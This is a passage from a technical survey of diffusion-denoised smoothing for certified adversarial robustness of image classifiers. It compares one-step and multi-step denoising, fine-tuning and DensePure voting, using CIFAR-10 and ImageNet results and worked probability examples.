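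On CIFAR-10, with a diffusion model of 50 million parameters and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT), the defence certified 76.7% of the full test set at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5, 45.3% at 0.75 and 32.1% at 1.0. SmoothAdv, the strongest competitor with access to extra training data, certified 74.9%, 63.4%, 51.9% and 39.6% at the same radii. The two are nearly level at 0.5, and SmoothAdv is ahead at the two larger radii.

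Repeat measurements have produced lower figures. Sun and colleagues used the same ImageNet models at σ = 0.5 and certified 64.4% at radius 0.5, compared with 67.8% originally. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75, they certified 35.3%, compared with 45.3% originally, but they used a tenth as many copies, and that radius is close to the largest that can be certified. A difference of two or three points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better.

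### One denoiser for every noise level

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each σ, which seems sensible when the defence uses only one noise level. Carlini and colleagues tested this idea by training seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. They measured how often a pretrained ViT correctly labelled images after one denoiser call, which gives plain accuracy rather than certified accuracy.

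| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| Those three levels | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Every level from 0 to 0.25 | 84.5% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| Every level from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

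A denoiser trained on a single noise level is nearly useless at any other. Surprisingly, it also performs worse at its own level than a denoiser trained on the full range. At σ = 0.5, the single-level denoiser gave 60.1% accuracy, while the full-range one gave 72.3%.

In theory the specialist should do just as well, because the posterior mean at σ = 0.5 does not depend on other noise levels and a perfectly trained specialist would return it too. The 12-point gap therefore shows how far the specialist is from the ideal. It is unclear from the experiment why the wider range helps. Perhaps the network learns details from lightly noisy images that it can also use when the noise is heavier. At σ = 1.0, however, the model trained on the full range did slightly worse than the one trained up to 1.0.

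A defender can use one ordinary pretrained diffusion model for every noise level σ worth testing, and it is likely to denoise better than a specialised model of the same size.

### Teaching the classifier to read blurred images

Some of the accuracy lost at high noise can be recovered, because the blurred image still contains information that a classifier trained on sharp photographs cannot use well.

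The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images with their original labels. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy from 55.7% to 63.8% at radius 0.5 and from 26.1% to 36.4% at radius 1.0, while its clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.9%. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet roughly matched the much larger ViT without fine-tuning (63.0% at radius 0.5), although the ViT had been trained on far more data. Fine-tuning helped the ViT less, raising its accuracy at that radius to 65.5%. The denoiser was the same throughout, so much of the Wide-ResNet's original deficit must have come from its unfamiliarity with denoised images.

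Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) study this mismatch in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that a model's inputs in use differ from those it was trained on. Using 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the distance between the clean image and its one-step reconstruction grew steadily with σ, both in pixels and on a measure of perceptual similarity. They attribute this to errors in the predicted noise, and write the reconstruction as the clean image plus σ times that error, as in the pixel example above. Better noise prediction would not remove the shift entirely, because even an ideal denoiser returns the posterior mean and not the original image.

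Their remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on difficult noise as well as typical noise. For each training image, they add random noise, denoise the result in one call, and calculate how the noise should change to increase the classifier's error. They adjust the noise one step in that direction, denoise again, and train the classifier on the result. This takes much less compute than retraining the diffusion model, which stays unchanged.

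On ImageNet, with a smaller version of BEiT, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62% with the pretrained classifier, 68% after ordinary fine-tuning and 74% with the new method. At radius 3.0 the figures were 13%, 22% and 29%. The test used only 100 images, so the difference between 68% and 74% is six images. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images and a ResNet-110, the order was the same at radius 0.5, with accuracies of 45.2%, 57.0% and 62.8%. At the lowest noise level, however, the new method had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than ordinary fine-tuning (76.4% against 79.0%).

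Fine-tuning can also do harm when the denoised image no longer shows the labelled object, which can happen even with one-step denoising at σ = 1.0. Training on such an image teaches the classifier to apply the label to something else. Jang and colleagues therefore train only on denoised images that the classifier currently labels correctly. This also excludes images that still show the right object but that the classifier cannot yet recognise, so they repeat the selection throughout training as the classifier improves. They also add adversarial training, but only for originals whose denoised copies are all classified correctly.

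That last restriction is essential. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 fell to 11.2%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. The full method trades some clean accuracy for larger radii. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning at the same σ, clean accuracy fell from 54.4% to 48.1%, while certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose from 17.3% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues updated only 0.9 million parameters, about 1% of the classifier.

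### Certified results since 2022

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, again taking the best noise level for each radius.

| Defence | Images tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | not reported |
| Jang and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | 30.7% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% |
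| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% |

At radius 0.5, results have changed by little more than sampling error. Progress is clearer at radius 2.0, where Jang and colleagues gained ten points over the original defence on an equally large test, using a classifier less than a third the size. Hedayatnia and colleagues report still higher figures, but they tested on 100 images, too few to establish a lead of two or three points.

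Lei and colleagues aimed mainly at speed. They train one network to give similar internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to output labels directly, so no separate denoiser is needed. With 10,000 copies, their base model certified an ImageNet image in 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for their re-run of the one-step defence. The larger model in the table took 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 copies. The method needs special training, including separate fine-tuning for each noise level, so a defender can no longer simply combine two existing models.

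*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) uses several noise levels instead of a single σ. The method starts with the highest level and accepts its label only if the vote is sufficiently one-sided. Otherwise it moves down to the next level. An attacker might cause a confident vote for a wrong label at one of the noisier levels, so the certified radius has to rule that out as well. In one experiment, the cascade together with a fine-tuned denoiser raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

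The cascade can fail when a vote is confident but wrong. Jeong and Shin trace some of these votes to the denoiser, which may turn a very noisy image into one of a particular class because of the image's background. They fine-tune the denoiser to give consistent outputs when the original image is recoverable and varied outputs when it is not. The varied outputs split the vote, so the cascade moves on to a lower noise level.

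Sun and colleagues instead train a second network to choose σ for each image. An attacker could target that choice, as with the sample-specific noise in the previous section, which would normally break the certificate. They therefore apply randomized smoothing to the choice as well, and use the smaller of the two resulting radii. This takes about 60% more computing time. On ImageNet it certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. In the same tests, the original defence with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at every radius up to 1.5, with 64.4% at radius 0.5, but certified nothing at 2.0. Choosing σ for each image is therefore useful mainly to a defender who needs some coverage at large radii, since a fixed, low σ works better when perturbations are known to stay small.

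## Denoising in many steps: how the denoiser comes to decide the class

Calling the diffusion model many times in sequence produces a sharp picture, whereas a single call produces a blurry average. The noisy image no longer contains all the detail of the original, so the model has to supply the rest, and sometimes the finished picture belongs to a different class from the original.

### One reverse step, followed through the same pixel

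In the standard sampler, a step from timestep t to t − 1 combines the estimated clean image x̂, the current noisy image x_t and fresh noise:

x_{t−1} = a · x̂ + b · x_t + c · fresh noise

Write β for 1 − α_t/α_{t−1}, the small amount of noise variance that the forward process adds at this timestep. The weights are then

a = √α_{t−1} · β / (1 − α_t)

b = √(1 − β) · (1 − α_{t−1}) / (1 − α_t)

c = √(β · (1 − α_{t−1}) / (1 − α_t))

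The pixel in the previous section's example had a noisy value of −0.179 at timestep 145, and the network estimated its clean value as 0.30. On the linear schedule the weights at that timestep are a = 0.013, b = 0.987 and c = 0.054. The pixel's next value is therefore −0.173 plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.054.

The estimate moves the pixel by 0.006, while the fresh noise typically moves it about nine times as far. But over 145 steps, the moves from the estimate mostly point the same way and add up, while those from the noise partly cancel. The estimate's share of the mixture also grows as the noise falls, reaching about 15% by timestep 10. At the last step, the sampler returns the estimate itself.

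Each step leaves the image with slightly less noise, at the level the schedule sets for the new timestep. The network processes the result like any clean image with that much noise added, although the step has added no information about the original. It can therefore treat a chance pattern in the fresh noise as weak evidence for a feature, such as an ear. Its next estimate then contains a little more of that ear, the next step moves the image towards that estimate, and later steps fill in the ear.

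### The argument that extra steps lose information

Carlini and colleagues argue for stopping after one call to the denoiser. At that call, they say, the denoiser already has all the available information about the original image. Each later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information. When the denoiser determines how to fill in the image, it also does part of the classification.

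Their examples are ImageNet pictures with noise of σ = 1.0, the highest level they certified. After one call to the denoiser, the images are blurry but mostly faithful to the originals. After the full sequence of steps, they look more like photographs, with fine detail that the originals did not have, and some show a different object. An appendix repeats the comparison with several random seeds and marks which results the classifier labels correctly.

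The paper says that classifiers are more accurate on one-step images than on fully denoised ones, but it supports this with pictures and gives no accuracy table. Its only table on multi-step denoising covers a deterministic sampler, which did better than a single call to the denoiser. The pictures also use about four times as much noise as DiffPure does on ImageNet. They show that iterative denoising can change what an image depicts, but not how often this happens at ordinary noise levels.

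### What follows from the loss of information

The argument rests on a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. A procedure that works from x_t alone, with or without extra random numbers, cannot produce an output that carries more information about the original x than x_t does:

I(x; output) ≤ I(x; x_t)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The inequality holds whether the denoiser is called once or a hundred times, and it also applies to the classifier that follows. It sets an upper limit for every method but does not determine how far below that limit each method falls.

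In principle, a single call to an ideal denoiser loses no information about the noisy image. *Convergent Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Annealed Noise Levels* (2026) proves that different noisy images always have different posterior means, provided that the noisy image leaves some uncertainty in every direction. *Provable Convergence of Plug-and-Play Priors with MMSE denoisers* (2020) credits this result to Gribonval. Someone who knew the ideal denoiser exactly could therefore recover the noisy image from the blurry one. Adding fresh noise prevents this, because many different noisy images can then lead to the same output.

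A noisy image contains at least as much information as any denoised version of it, yet ordinary classifiers are far less accurate on it because they can't use the information in that form. A purifier can therefore discard information and still raise accuracy. Whether many steps do harm depends on what the sampler discards and on how accurately the classifier labels blurry images.

### Twice the squared error

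Drawing one image instead of averaging adds error, which is easiest to calculate as squared error. For a given noisy image x_t, let μ be the posterior mean of the true image x, and let V be the expected squared distance between x and μ. An ideal one-step denoiser returns μ, so its expected squared error is V.

An ideal stochastic sampler returns an image x̂ drawn from the same distribution as x, given x_t, but independently of it. Its error is

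E‖x̂ − x‖² = E‖x̂ − μ‖² + E‖x − μ‖² − 2 E[(x̂ − μ) · (x − μ)]

The first two terms each equal V. The last is zero, because x̂ and x vary independently around μ. The total is 2V, twice the error of the mean.

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) uses the same calculation to show that restored photographs can be perfectly realistic with at most twice the minimum squared error, a loss of 3 decibels on the usual logarithmic scale. In one example in *Listening to the Noise* (2024), the posterior mean beat a posterior sample by about that amount. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) concludes that, for unbiased restoration methods, uncertainty rises as the output becomes more realistic, and the error cannot be smaller than that uncertainty.

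With real networks, the ratio is often below 2. On the faces that Kawar and colleagues tested, it fell as the noise increased. Exact means and exact samples would give a ratio of 2 at every noise level, so either the network's estimate was not quite the mean or the sampler's outputs varied too little.

Invented detail is hard to detect from the noisy image alone. Kawar and colleagues subtracted each output from its noisy input and checked whether the remainder looked like Gaussian noise of the right strength. In almost all their tests it did, even for outputs with conflicting details, so the check could not distinguish real details from invented ones.

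### From 70% to 58%

Squared error does not determine the label, so the effect on classification needs its own calculation. Suppose that, given the noisy image, there is a 70% chance that the original belonged to class A and a 30% chance that it belonged to class B. An ideal stochastic sampler produces an image of A in 70% of runs and an image of B in the rest. Even a perfect classifier can then be right only when the sample and the original belong to the same class:

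0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

Always answering A would be right 70% of the time. Sampling is right 12 percentage points less often because it sometimes produces the less probable class, and the classifier then receives only a convincing picture of that class. Repeating the whole process and taking a majority vote could recover the loss.

With two classes, if the more probable one has probability p, the loss in accuracy is (2p − 1)(1 − p). It is zero when the classes are equally likely, peaks at 12.5 points when p = 0.75, and falls below one point at p = 0.99. With many classes it can be larger. If class A has a 50% chance and the other 50% is spread thinly over hundreds of classes, always answering A is right half the time, while sampling is right only about a quarter of the time. Sampling at most doubles the lowest achievable error rate, so it reduces accuracy only slightly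 when the noise leaves the class almost certain.

The loss of information is steeper than the loss of accuracy. Suppose half of all noisy images have a 70% chance of coming from class A and a 30% chance of coming from class B, and the other half have the reverse. A noisy image then carries 0.119 bits about the original class, while the label of one posterior sample carries 0.019 bits.

A one-step defence may not reach 70%, because the classifier still has to recognise A in a blurry average. The survey *Image Denoising* (2023) points out that this average lies outside the set of natural images, whereas a posterior sample lies within it. If the blur makes the classifier wrong more than 42% of the time, it would do better with the sharp sample.

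### Where the odds come from

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, derive the distribution of the sampler's output. With an exact score and infinitely small steps, the probability density of producing a clean image x is proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where p(x) is the density of x among clean images and y is the input to the reverse process, rescaled to full strength. The sampler therefore favours images that are both common and close to the input.

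The first factor depends on the diffusion model's training data. If A is much more common than B in that data, an ambiguous image is more likely to become an A, even if the two classes are equally common where the defender uses the system. Xiao and colleagues conclude that classes with high density, far from other classes, tend to have larger robust regions. Rare classes that resemble common ones get less protection under the same formula.

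An attack acts through the second factor. Adding a perturbation δ to y multiplies the odds of a clean image x₁ over another, x₂, by exp(δ · (x₁ − x₂) / σ²). This shifts the odds before the first denoising call, and neither averaging over the clean images nor drawing one of them can reverse the shift. More noise reduces the shift, because σ² is in the denominator, but it also weakens the genuine evidence about the original image.

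Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, consider a one-dimensional dataset with only two equally common values, +1 and −1, which can stand for classes A and B. With noise of standard deviation 1, a noisy value of 0.42 has a 70% probability of coming from A, and the posterior mean is 0.40. If an attacker shifts the noisy value down by 0.5, the probability of A drops to 46%.

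In the same example, suppose a stochastic sampler makes only two calls to the denoiser, with an intermediate noise level of 0.5. The first call gives 0.40, after which the sampler moves to 0.41 and adds fresh noise of standard deviation 0.43. If that noise were zero, the second call would give A a probability of 96%, because it is calculated for the lower noise level, although the true probability is still 70%. With the noise included, the input to the second call is positive in 83% of runs. A classifier that uses the sign is correct 63% of the time, compared with 70% for a single call and 58% for an ideal sampler.

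### Why a deterministic sampler can still be wrong

A deterministic sampler replaces the fresh noise with the noise that the network has just predicted:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · predicted noise

For the pixel at −0.179, with an estimate of 0.30 and predicted noise of −1.0, the next value is −0.176. This step uses no random numbers, so the argument about fresh noise does not apply. For smooth distributions, the ideal version with infinitely small steps is one-to-one, like the posterior mean.

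In the two-value example, Li and colleagues show that a deterministic sampler maps every positive noisy value to +1 and every negative one to −1, so the output always belongs to the more probable class. The table compares the methods for a noisy value of 0.42 and a classifier that assigns the class by sign.

| Method | Output | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.40 | 70% |
| Deterministic sampler, many calls | always +1 | 70% |
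| Stochastic sampler, two calls | positive in 83% of runs | 63% |
| Stochastic sampler, many calls | +1 in 70% of runs, −1 in 30% | 58% |

The deterministic sampler is still wrong whenever the original was −1, and its sharp output gives no sign of the 30% risk. Running it again on the same noisy image returns the same answer, so agreement between repeats is no evidence that the answer is right. (In a purifier the answer can still differ between runs, because the defender draws new noise before denoising starts.)

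The sampler also doesn't always choose the more probable class. Suppose 70% of the data are −1 and 30% are +1. The sampler has to reproduce these proportions, and in one dimension its paths cannot cross, so it sends the lowest 70% of noisy values to −1 and the rest to +1. With noise of standard deviation 1, the dividing line is at 0.28, but +1 is the more probable original only above 0.42. A noisy value of 0.35 therefore always becomes +1, although that is right only 46% of the time. In this example, the effect on overall accuracy is tiny: the sampler is right 85.9% of the time, compared with 86.1% for always choosing the more probable class.

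Photographs have far more dimensions, and no general formula gives the location of the dividing surfaces. Li and colleagues point out that the deterministic process guarantees only that noisy images as a group turn into realistic images as a group. That is enough for generating pictures, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular picture keeps its meaning.

Their own purifier uses a consistency model, a network trained to jump straight to the end of the deterministic path. One call to it returns a sharp endpoint instead of an average, so the risk of a confident change of class depends on the kind of output as well as the number of calls.

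### Two runs from the same noisy image

The 58% in the example is also the probability that two independent samples from the same noisy image belong to the same class. Given the noisy image, the original follows the same distribution as the samples, so a sample matches the original's class as often as it matches another sample's. An experimenter can therefore estimate how often ideal sampling preserves the class, without knowing the true label, by running the reverse process twice and comparing the classes of the results.

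Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, made this comparison with trained networks. They stopped the reverse process at a chosen time, copied the noisy image, and continued both copies with independent noise. A classifier with over 95% accuracy labelled the two results. They used five datasets with two classes each, including pandas and seashores from ImageNet. The two labels agreed half the time, as expected by chance, when the image was copied with heavy noise, and almost always when it was copied with light noise.

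They call the changeover speciation and predict when it happens from Λ, the variance of the training images along the direction in which the images differ most. They assume that this direction separates the classes. The class becomes uncertain when the noise hides that difference, at about α = 1/Λ. For their CIFAR-10 pair, Λ was 16.7, so α ≈ 0.06, which the linear schedule reaches at about timestep 530. For their 32-pixel ImageNet pair, the timestep is about 500. Both are far beyond timesteps 100 and 150, which DiffPure uses on those datasets.

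Pandas and seashores are easy to tell apart. By the same reasoning, the denoiser should confuse classes that differ less, such as two similar breeds of dog, at lower noise levels.

Biroli and colleagues expect the timing to be the same for deterministic samplers, because deterministic and stochastic samplers pass through the same distributions of noisy images. This argument applies to the whole population of images. A deterministic sampler always gives the same result for two copies of one noisy image, so the copying test cannot measure how often it changes the class. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) adds that the point at which a path commits to a class, which is the point that matters for a purifier, need not coincide with the point at which separate peaks appear in the distribution.

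### Noising and denoising ImageNet pictures

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, used almost the same procedure as a purifier. They added noise to real 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet images up to a chosen timestep t, then ran the full stochastic reverse process back to zero. Their diffusion model had 1,000 timesteps and received no class label, so it had only the noisy image to work from.

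At small t, only details such as a leopard's eyes changed. Around the middle of the schedule, the class changed abruptly. The new objects often kept features of the old ones. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. At higher noise, it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another series, a car's headlights became sofa armrests of the same shape.

To measure this, the researchers passed 10,000 original images and their reconstructions through ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and compared its activations layer by layer. Similarity in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, declined smoothly as t increased. At the output layer, which scores the classes, it fell sharply near t = 500. Beyond that point similarity was highest in the early layers, so the reconstructions had kept more of the originals' small features than of their overall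 identity.

Ho and colleagues earlier reported the opposite for heavy noise on faces, where only large-scale features seemed to survive. Sclocchi and colleagues disagree, and their evidence is broader, since the earlier claim was based on looking at individual images. The datasets may also explain part of the disagreement, because a face that changes into another face keeps its overall layout.

They explain the abrupt change with a simplified model in which a class consists of parts, each part of smaller parts, and so on. Only some combinations of parts are valid. When the noise is light, the denoiser can infer a damaged part from its neighbours, and its certainty grows at each higher level. Under heavy noise, its uncertainty grows instead.

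In one version of the model, each part consists of two smaller ones, there are 32 possible symbols at every level, and a quarter of all pairs are valid. If p is the average probability assigned to the correct symbol at one level, the probability at the next level up is approximately

p′ = [p² + 0.0069 · (1 − p²)] / [p² + 0.25 · (1 − p²)]

A starting value of 35% at the lowest level gives 97% for the class after ten applications of this formula, while 25% gives 3%, which is chance for 32 classes. The threshold is about 29%, so a small change in the evidence for individual parts can decide whether denoising preserves the class.

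When an image does change, many parts of it tend to change together. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) divided ImageNet pictures into patches and measured how strongly changes in one patch correlated with changes in others. The results agreed qualitatively with the hierarchical model, in which the correlated regions are largest at the class transition. A wrong reconstruction can therefore be consistent throughout, which gives the classifier little evidence of the error.

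### What the transition implies for a purifier

On the linear schedule, the midpoint corresponds to σ ≈ 1.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. DiffPure uses σ = 0.26 on ImageNet, well below the transition, so it should rarely turn a leopard into a butterfly. The pictures from Carlini and colleagues use σ = 1.0, or timestep 397, which is much closer to the point where the class typically changes, so their warning applies most strongly to purifiers that use heavy noise.

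Denoising can still change an image's label below the transition. The published similarity curves show the most common value among the 10,000 images, so they reveal little about the images that change class early. They also compare whole sets of class scores, which may change only slightly when one breed of dog replaces another, even though the label is then wrong.

Where the transition occurs also depends on the task. Eyeglasses on faces, for instance, remained recognisable at much higher noise than DiffPure uses on ImageNet. A defender can locate the transition for a particular dataset by recording how often the label changes in the clean-image tests for choosing t*. Visual similarity is a poor substitute for that test, because textures and small parts can remain after the class has changed.

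These forward-backward experiments all used clean images and random noise, so the results show how often purification changes a class by accident. An attacker chooses a perturbation that favours another class, and can look for images already close to the boundary. Such images may well change class at noise levels where ordinary ones do not, so the midpoint of the schedule is not a safe upper limit for t*.

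## Choosing the number of denoising steps

After fixing t*, the defender must choose how many times to call the diffusion model to remove the noise. A single call reduces the risk of generating an image of the wrong class. But Carlini and colleagues found a multi-step sampler that beat their one-step method. Xiao and colleagues found that extra steps could raise or lower certified accuracy, depending on whether the defence ran the sampler once or took a vote over many runs.

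### DensePure: many steps and a vote

Xiao and colleagues call their defence DensePure. It treats each noisy copy of the input in three stages:

1. Run a stochastic sampler from t* down to zero in b steps, at evenly spaced timesteps. (With t* = 259 and b = 10, that is about every 26th timestep.)
2. Repeat this from the same noisy copy with fresh random numbers, until there are K denoised images.
3. Classify all K images and return the most frequent label.

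With b = 1, the procedure reduces to one-step denoising, and the vote has no effect because all K images are identical. The main experiments use b = 10 and K = 40.

The design comes from the theorem, described in the previous section, that an ideal sampler favours clean images that are both common and close to its input. Xiao and colleagues then analyse a simpler purifier that always returns the single most probable clean image. Let y be the attacked input and x₀ an image of the correct class. The purifier returns an image of the correct class if, for every image x′ of another class,

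(y − x₀) · (x′ − x₀) < ½‖x′ − x₀‖² + σ² · ln(p(x₀) / p(x′))

If x₀ and x′ are equally common, this just requires y to be closer to x₀ than to x′. If x₀ is more common, the boundary moves towards x′ by σ² · ln(p(x₀)/p(x′)) divided by the distance between them. For two images 10 units apart, with x₀ a hundred times as common and σ = 0.5, the boundary moves by only 0.12 units.

The safe region for a class is the union of these regions around all its images, so the purifier can turn an image of one cat into an image of another and the label will still be right. This union may be much larger than the region around x₀ alone, but finding the largest safe radius inside it is usually intractable. A trained network also only approximates the ideal sampler, and the KL divergence between the two depends on the network's accumulated error in estimating the score. The certificate therefore still comes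 from randomized smoothing, as in the one-step defence.

The vote differs slightly from the purifier in the theorem because it favours the class with the most total probability, which may not contain the single most probable image. Total probability is the better criterion for classification.

### How much a vote recovers

In the earlier 70/30 example, one posterior sample gave the right label 58% of the time, compared with 70% for always answering A. With three samples, A wins the vote with probability

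0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The vote is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216 = 0.614. Larger votes approach 70% (splitting ties evenly):

| Samples in the vote | A wins | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 66.0% |
| 40 | 99.6% | 69.8% |

Voting cannot raise accuracy above 70%, however many votes are taken, because it removes the sampler's randomness but adds no information about the original input. If an attack has already made the wrong class more probable, more votes make the wrong answer more consistent.

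This inner vote repeats the denoising on one noisy copy, whereas randomized smoothing draws a new noisy copy for each vote, and only the randomized smoothing vote produces a certificate. Forty denoising runs on each of 10,000 noisy copies therefore count as 10,000 votes towards the certificate.

The inner vote can still greatly enlarge the certified radius. Suppose that, for every noisy copy of an image, each denoising run has a 90% chance of giving the correct label. With one run per copy, about 90% of the copies get the correct label, and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.61. With 40 runs per copy, the inner vote is almost always correct, so nearly all 10,000 copies agree and the radius rises to about 1.6.

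The inner vote can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose runs on 60% of the noisy copies give the wrong label 55% of the time, while runs on the other 40% give the correct label 90% of the time. With a single run per copy, 63% of the labels are correct. With a large inner vote, the first group of copies all get the wrong label, and the correct share drops to 40%.

### What DensePure gained, and what it cost

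Xiao and colleagues found that increasing b, the number of steps, lowered certified accuracy without a vote but raised it with one. They suggest that extra steps improve image quality but add randomness, which makes a single run more likely to end in the wrong class. The vote removes most of that randomness. Accuracy also rose with K and had almost levelled off by 40.

The table compares DensePure with one-step denoising on ImageNet. Both use the same diffusion model and BEiT classifier. Radii and σ are on the 0-to-1 scale.

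| Radius | σ | One step | DensePure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 47.0% | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 19.0% | 25.8% |

The test used 500 images, so the gain at radius 2.0 is 56 images, too many to attribute to chance. But the one-step figures come from a new run, and some are well above those Carlini and colleagues published. At radius 1.5, the new run certified 47.0% of images, compared with 38.1% originally. Comparing DensePure's 54.6% with the original figure would more than double its apparent advantage.

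On CIFAR-10, with a ViT classifier, certified accuracy rose from 56.2% to 64.6% at radius 0.5 and from 31.0% to 37.4% at radius 1.0. Clean accuracy hardly changed at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, but rose from 49.4% to 55.0% at σ = 1.0.

With K = 40 and b = 10, each noisy copy takes 400 calls to the diffusion model instead of one, plus 40 passes through the classifier. Certifying an ImageNet image with 10,000 copies takes four million calls. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) puts the time at about 300,000 seconds, or three and a half days, on one NVIDIA 3090 card. At that rate, a test on 500 images would take one card almost five years.

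A setting that uses less compute, with b = 2 and K = 10, takes 20 calls per copy. Xiao and colleagues report that it still beat one-step denoising at all three noise levels with two ResNet classifiers.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that even the one-step defence took more than eight times as long to run on ImageNet as randomized smoothing without a denoiser. The paper also proposes a faster method that outperforms the other defences in its comparison, but the diffusion-based defences still do better on ImageNet.

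### Later tests with smaller gains

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, repeated the comparison on 250 ImageNet images at higher noise levels, with a schedule reduced to 20 timesteps. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0, which is the share of images whose correct label wins a majority with statistical confidence. (The paper does not state the pixel scale of σ, but the one-step result at σ = 1.0 is close to the 60.0% that Carlini and colleagues measured on the 0-to-1 scale.)

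| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, one run | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |

At σ = 1.0, a single multi-step run scored 4.4 points lower than one step, and five votes only made up the difference. At the two higher noise levels, five votes gave a clear improvement. Xiao and colleagues had found a three-point gain at σ = 1.0, but they used 40 votes.

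Voting did not improve plain clean accuracy, which also counts images whose correct label leads without a confident majority. At σ = 1.5, accuracy fell from 58.0% with one run to 55.2% with five votes. Shpilevskiy and colleagues attribute such losses to ambiguous images, where the inner vote strengthens a wrong label that was already slightly ahead for many noisy copies. The drop is only seven images, so its size is uncertain.

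They also tested their own sampler, which mixes some of the input back in at each step until it has used up the amount of information the certificate allows. It can then continue with ordinary random steps or finish in a single call. Finishing in a single call gave higher clean accuracy at every noise level, for example 60.0% instead of 58.0% at σ = 1.5.

Chen and colleagues compared one-step denoising with DensePure on 512 ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, using a ResNet-50 classifier. One-step denoising was slightly ahead at radius 0.25 (37.5% against 35.4%) and radius 0.5 (30.7% against 29.3%), while DensePure was ahead at radius 0.75 (26.0% against 24.6%). Each gap amounts to about 7 to 11 images. They enlarged the denoised images to 256 pixels before classification, so the classifier received somewhat blurry images from both methods. This may have reduced the benefit of a sharper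 sampler.

### A deterministic sampler, which needs no vote

Carlini and colleagues tested a deterministic sampler from *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. They set its starting noise to the chosen σ and ran 18 steps. The sampler calls the network twice in every step except the last, so 18 steps take 35 calls. The table gives the clean accuracy of two CIFAR-10 classifiers without fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

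| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | 18 steps | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| ViT | One step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| ViT | 18 steps | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The sampler was more accurate in every case, so one call is not generally more accurate than many. The gain depends heavily on the classifier. At σ = 1.0, it was 18 points for the Wide-ResNet and 3.2 points for the ViT, which had been pretrained on far more data.

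With one-step denoising, the ViT led the Wide-ResNet by 15 points at σ = 1.0. With 18 steps, the two were almost level, at 54.0% and 53.8%. Both classifiers label more than 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so most of the remaining errors probably occur because the sampler produces a clear picture of the wrong class, which a better classifier cannot correct.

The experiment measured only clean accuracy. Changing the denoiser may also have a larger effect than the 3.2-point gain for the ViT. In the experiment with different training ranges, the same kind of ViT scored 44.8% at σ = 1.0 after one call to a newly trained diffusion model, six points lower than the one-step result here.

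Li and colleagues point out that a deterministic sampler also avoids the computation needed for an inner vote. They fine-tuned their one-call consistency model to keep its output perceptually similar to the original, and report an average gain of about 5% over ordinary one-step denoising with the same amount of computation.

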